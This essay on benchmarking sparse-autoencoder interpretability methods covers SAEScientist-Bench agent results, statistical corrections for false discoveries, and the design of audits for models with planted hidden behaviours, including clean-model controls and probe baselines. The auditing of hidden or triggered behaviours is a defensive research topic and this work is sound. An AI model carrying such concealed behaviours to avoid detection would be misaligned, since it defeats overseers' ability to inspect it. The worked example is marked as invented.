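*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can make discoveries with SAEs. In each of its 20 tasks, an agent receives a description of a concept, such as Portuguese, weather forecasts or tax filing, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The agent writes texts, up to 64 at a time, and finds out which latents respond most strongly to them or how strongly particular latents respond. It then submits the latent it thinks best represents the concept.

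The agent receives the concept as input and has to find the latent, which makes this a known-concept task. Tan and colleagues leave searching without a given concept to future work.

Knowing the concept guides the whole search. When GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a Portuguese latent, it compared Portuguese passages with Spanish and Galician translations and with English text about Portuguese. The latent it finally chose was not among the 80 most active on any of its first eight passages, and appeared only when the agent asked for the top 500. An agent that did not know it was looking for Portuguese would have had little reason to make these comparisons or to request so many latents.

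The benchmark tests whether agents can interpret evidence about a latent correctly, which discovery also requires. Claude Opus 5 rejected a latent that responded strongly to a sentence about a cat after testing it on "Copycat killer" and finding an even stronger response. But in one Portuguese task, the same agent submitted a latent that responded more to an English translation (4.5) than to the Portuguese original (3.8). GLM-5.2 chose a latent for clinical symptoms that responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed this result as negligible. Agents that misread their own experiments when they know the concept will probably do no better when they have to discover it.

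The scoring compares each submission with a reference latent, in most cases one chosen by the benchmark's curators. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for the reference latents. The gap was small for telling texts with the concept from texts without it (92.9 against 98.9) and much larger for steering the model towards the concept (31.5 against 57.8). However, the curators used the evaluation texts to choose the reference latents, which gives those latents an advantage.

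A reference latent can also be a questionable answer. The one for Portuguese responded more strongly to an English text about the Portuguese language (33.7) than to a passage in Portuguese (21.0). Sol's latent did not respond to the English text, separated the evaluation texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference. But it scored 4 out of 100 on the remaining measure, which rewards latents for being among the most active in the dictionary. A discovery test should instead score the concept the investigator names and accept any latent that leads to it.

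The organisers could easily remove the concept's name from these tasks by giving the agent one pile of texts with the concept and one without, and asking what distinguishes them. For this version to be useful, the concepts would have to be hard to see in the text, because any language model given the two piles would immediately identify a concept like Portuguese.

### False discoveries among 16,384 latents

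Suppose an investigator compares two sets of texts on each of 16,384 latents and accepts every difference with a p-value below 0.05. If none of the latents really differs between the sets, about 5% will pass by chance, which is 819 false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction, which Movva and colleagues applied to their 20 concepts, lowers the threshold to

0.05 / 16,384 ≈ 0.000003

This correction keeps the chance of any false discovery to 5% or less, but it makes rare concepts harder to find. If the two sets are equal in size and a latent is irrelevant, the chance that all k of its activations fall in the set where the investigator expects them is 0.5ᵏ. Five activations are enough to pass at 0.05, but the corrected threshold requires 19. If a trigger occurs before one evasive reply in a thousand, the developer with the evasive chatbot would need about 19,000 evasive replies to see it 19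 times. The size of the dictionary matters much less, since 131,072 latents would raise the requirement only from 19 activations to 22.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/n

The procedure then accepts the first k latents. Under fairly general conditions, this keeps the expected share of false discoveries among them to 5%. If 100 latents pass, about five will be false, and the threshold for the hundredth is 0.0003, a hundred times Bonferroni's. They also require a minimum size of difference and have a language model screen what is left, which keeps only 0.2 to 4.0% of the candidates. In their system, the user first names a topic that the language model uses to judge relevance, but an open-ended search has no such topic.

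No correction removes differences that are real but irrelevant, such as the question marks in the harmful-intent data. The dictionary is another source of doubt. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that two different sets of concepts can produce exactly the same distribution of activations, in which case no amount of extra data would tell them apart. A finding is therefore more believable if it reappears in dictionaries from other training runs, and even more so if it holds up in an experiment that doesn't use a dictionary.

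### Models with nothing to find

An audit can also raise a false alarm about a whole model. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the agent could always report one without risking a false alarm, but auditors of real models do face that risk. If one real model in 20 has a hidden problem, and an audit flags 80% of those models and 30% of healthy ones, only 12% of its alarms will be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate from 30% to 2% would raise that to 68%, even if the audit caught no more of the real problems. A test in which every model has a planted behaviour cannot distinguish these two audits.

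A convincing test needs many clean models. If an auditor raises no false alarm on 59 of them, the organisers can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). The clean models should get the same amount of extra training as the others, on ordinary data in the same format, or the auditor could just look for signs of recent training. Some clean models will have oddities that nobody planted. The organisers should check each surprising report by experiment before counting it as false, because scoring strictly against the answer key would mark a real discovery as an error.

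They can test the auditor's tools in a similar way. Chanin's evaluation of SAE benchmarks included a perfect dictionary and three deliberately broken ones, two with random weights and one with its directions shuffled among its latents. In an audit, some investigators could receive a dictionary with shuffled descriptions. If these investigators find as many plants as the others, the successes came from chatting with the model or from general knowledge about AI, not from the dictionary.

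### A probe for everything the auditor can name

The test should also include a supervised baseline. A probe trained on the planted concept would be trained on the answer, but leaving probes out would make the test too easy for the SAE. The fairest baseline is a set of probes, one for every concept the auditor could list.

Before seeing the target model, the auditor might list 2,000 concepts with a language model's help and train a probe for each on examples the language model writes. At AxBench's prices, the examples would cost less than $20. The auditor then runs all the probes on the same activations the SAE user receives. For the evasive chatbot, the result is a list of concepts ranked by how much their scores differ between evasive and normal replies. The list has the same form as a list of latents, and its entries already have reliable names. Like the list of latents, it needs a correction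 for multiple comparisons, with a significance threshold of 0.05/2,000, or 0.000025.

Depositing the list before the answers are unsealed also lets outsiders check which plants were unanticipated. A plant counts as anticipated only if it is on the list, however obvious it may seem later. The bank might still help the auditor find an unlisted plant. For example, a probe for pharmacies would probably respond to many messages about medicines and put the auditor on the right track. The organisers should count that as a success, just as they would if a poor latent had suggested the answer.

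### Rivals without labels and a limit on reading

An SAE should also beat methods that need neither labels nor a list. Clustering did poorly on the labelled scenes, but it is easy enough to include. Language-model summaries are a stronger baseline, since Kempf and colleagues found them about as good as an SAE at describing how two models differ. They also looked for the tokens on which the models' predictions disagreed most, but this mostly found formatting.

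Individual neurons have recently become a serious rival as well. These are the intermediate values a layer computes before adding its result to the activation. Marks and colleagues gave up on using them in SHIFT because almost none were interpretable. But in October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in one open model have a single main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on the chosen thresholds. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that written descriptions of neurons in another model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will be active in a passage. However, the test compared passages that activate the neuron with random text, which is much easier to rule out than a near miss.

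Automatic descriptions of neurons can still mislead. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron that makes a model more likely to write "John", whether the name refers to the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, based on the texts that activate it, does not mention John. When they instead looked at what neurons contribute to the output, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

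Neurons have a practical advantage in audits because they are part of the model. AuditBench's dictionary came from the model before the hidden behaviours were planted, whereas an auditor can compare each neuron before and after. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that such comparisons help an auditor find them. Like SAEs, the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, which weakens one of the main reasons for training a dictionary.

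However, there may be many neurons to read. Tigges and colleagues could switch off about 92% of the neurons in the parts of the model they tested with little damage, but that still left 320 active neurons per layer on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

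Each method should have the same reading budget, such as 50 items per model, whether the items are latents, neurons, clusters or summaries. The biologist in the butterfly study looked at only five latents per pair. A latent ranked twelfth would count as a miss with a budget of five but a success with a budget of 50, so the organisers should report results for several budgets. More reading does not guarantee a better answer. In SAEScientist-Bench, Claude Opus 5 tested an average of 80 candidate latents per task and Claude Sonnet 5 tested 14, but they scored 65.4 and 65.0 overall. The organisers should count the compute used to train a dictionary separately, because one dictionary can serve many audits of the same model.

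### A worked example

This example is invented. An outside team plants 15 properties, one per model, and seals the answers. Auditors who have not seen the answers use five methods, each with the same reading budget.

| Method | Properties found, out of 15 | Of these, missed by the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of probes | 9 | – |
| Language-model summaries | 7 | 2 |
| SAE dictionary | 6 | 2 |
| Raw neurons | 5 | 1 |
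| Clustering | 3 | 0 |

The bank finds nine of the 15 properties (60%) and the dictionary finds six (40%), so an auditor who can use only one method should choose the bank. But for an auditor who already has the bank, what matters is how much the dictionary adds. It finds two of the six properties that the bank missed, which brings the combined total to 11 of 15, or 73%. A different dictionary that found eight properties, all among the bank's nine, would have a higher overall score (53%) but add nothing to the bank's results.

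The dictionary's added value also depends on which other methods the auditor has. If the summaries found one of the two properties that the bank missed and the dictionary caught, and the raw neurons found the other, the dictionary adds two properties to the bank alone, one to the bank and summaries together, and none to all four rivals together. False alarms also count against the dictionary. If its users raise four false alarms on 15 clean models and the bank's users raise one, the two extra discoveries come with three extra false alarms that someone has to investigate.

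The overlap between two methods gives a rough idea of what both have missed, even without an answer key. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in this way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The bank found nine properties and the dictionary six, with four in common, so the estimated total is

9 × 6 / 4 = 13.5

The true number is 15. Researchers studying a real model could apply the same formula to findings that experiments have confirmed. The estimate assumes that the two methods succeed independently, and it is too low if both tend to find the same easy concepts, which is likely.

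Fifteen planted properties are too few for a firm conclusion. The dictionary found two of the six properties that the bank missed, and the Wilson interval for that share runs from 10% to 70%. If it had found 20 of 60, the interval would narrow to between 23% and 46%. If the bank missed properties at the same rate, getting 60 misses would take about 150 planted properties, more than ten times the 14 behaviours in AuditBench.
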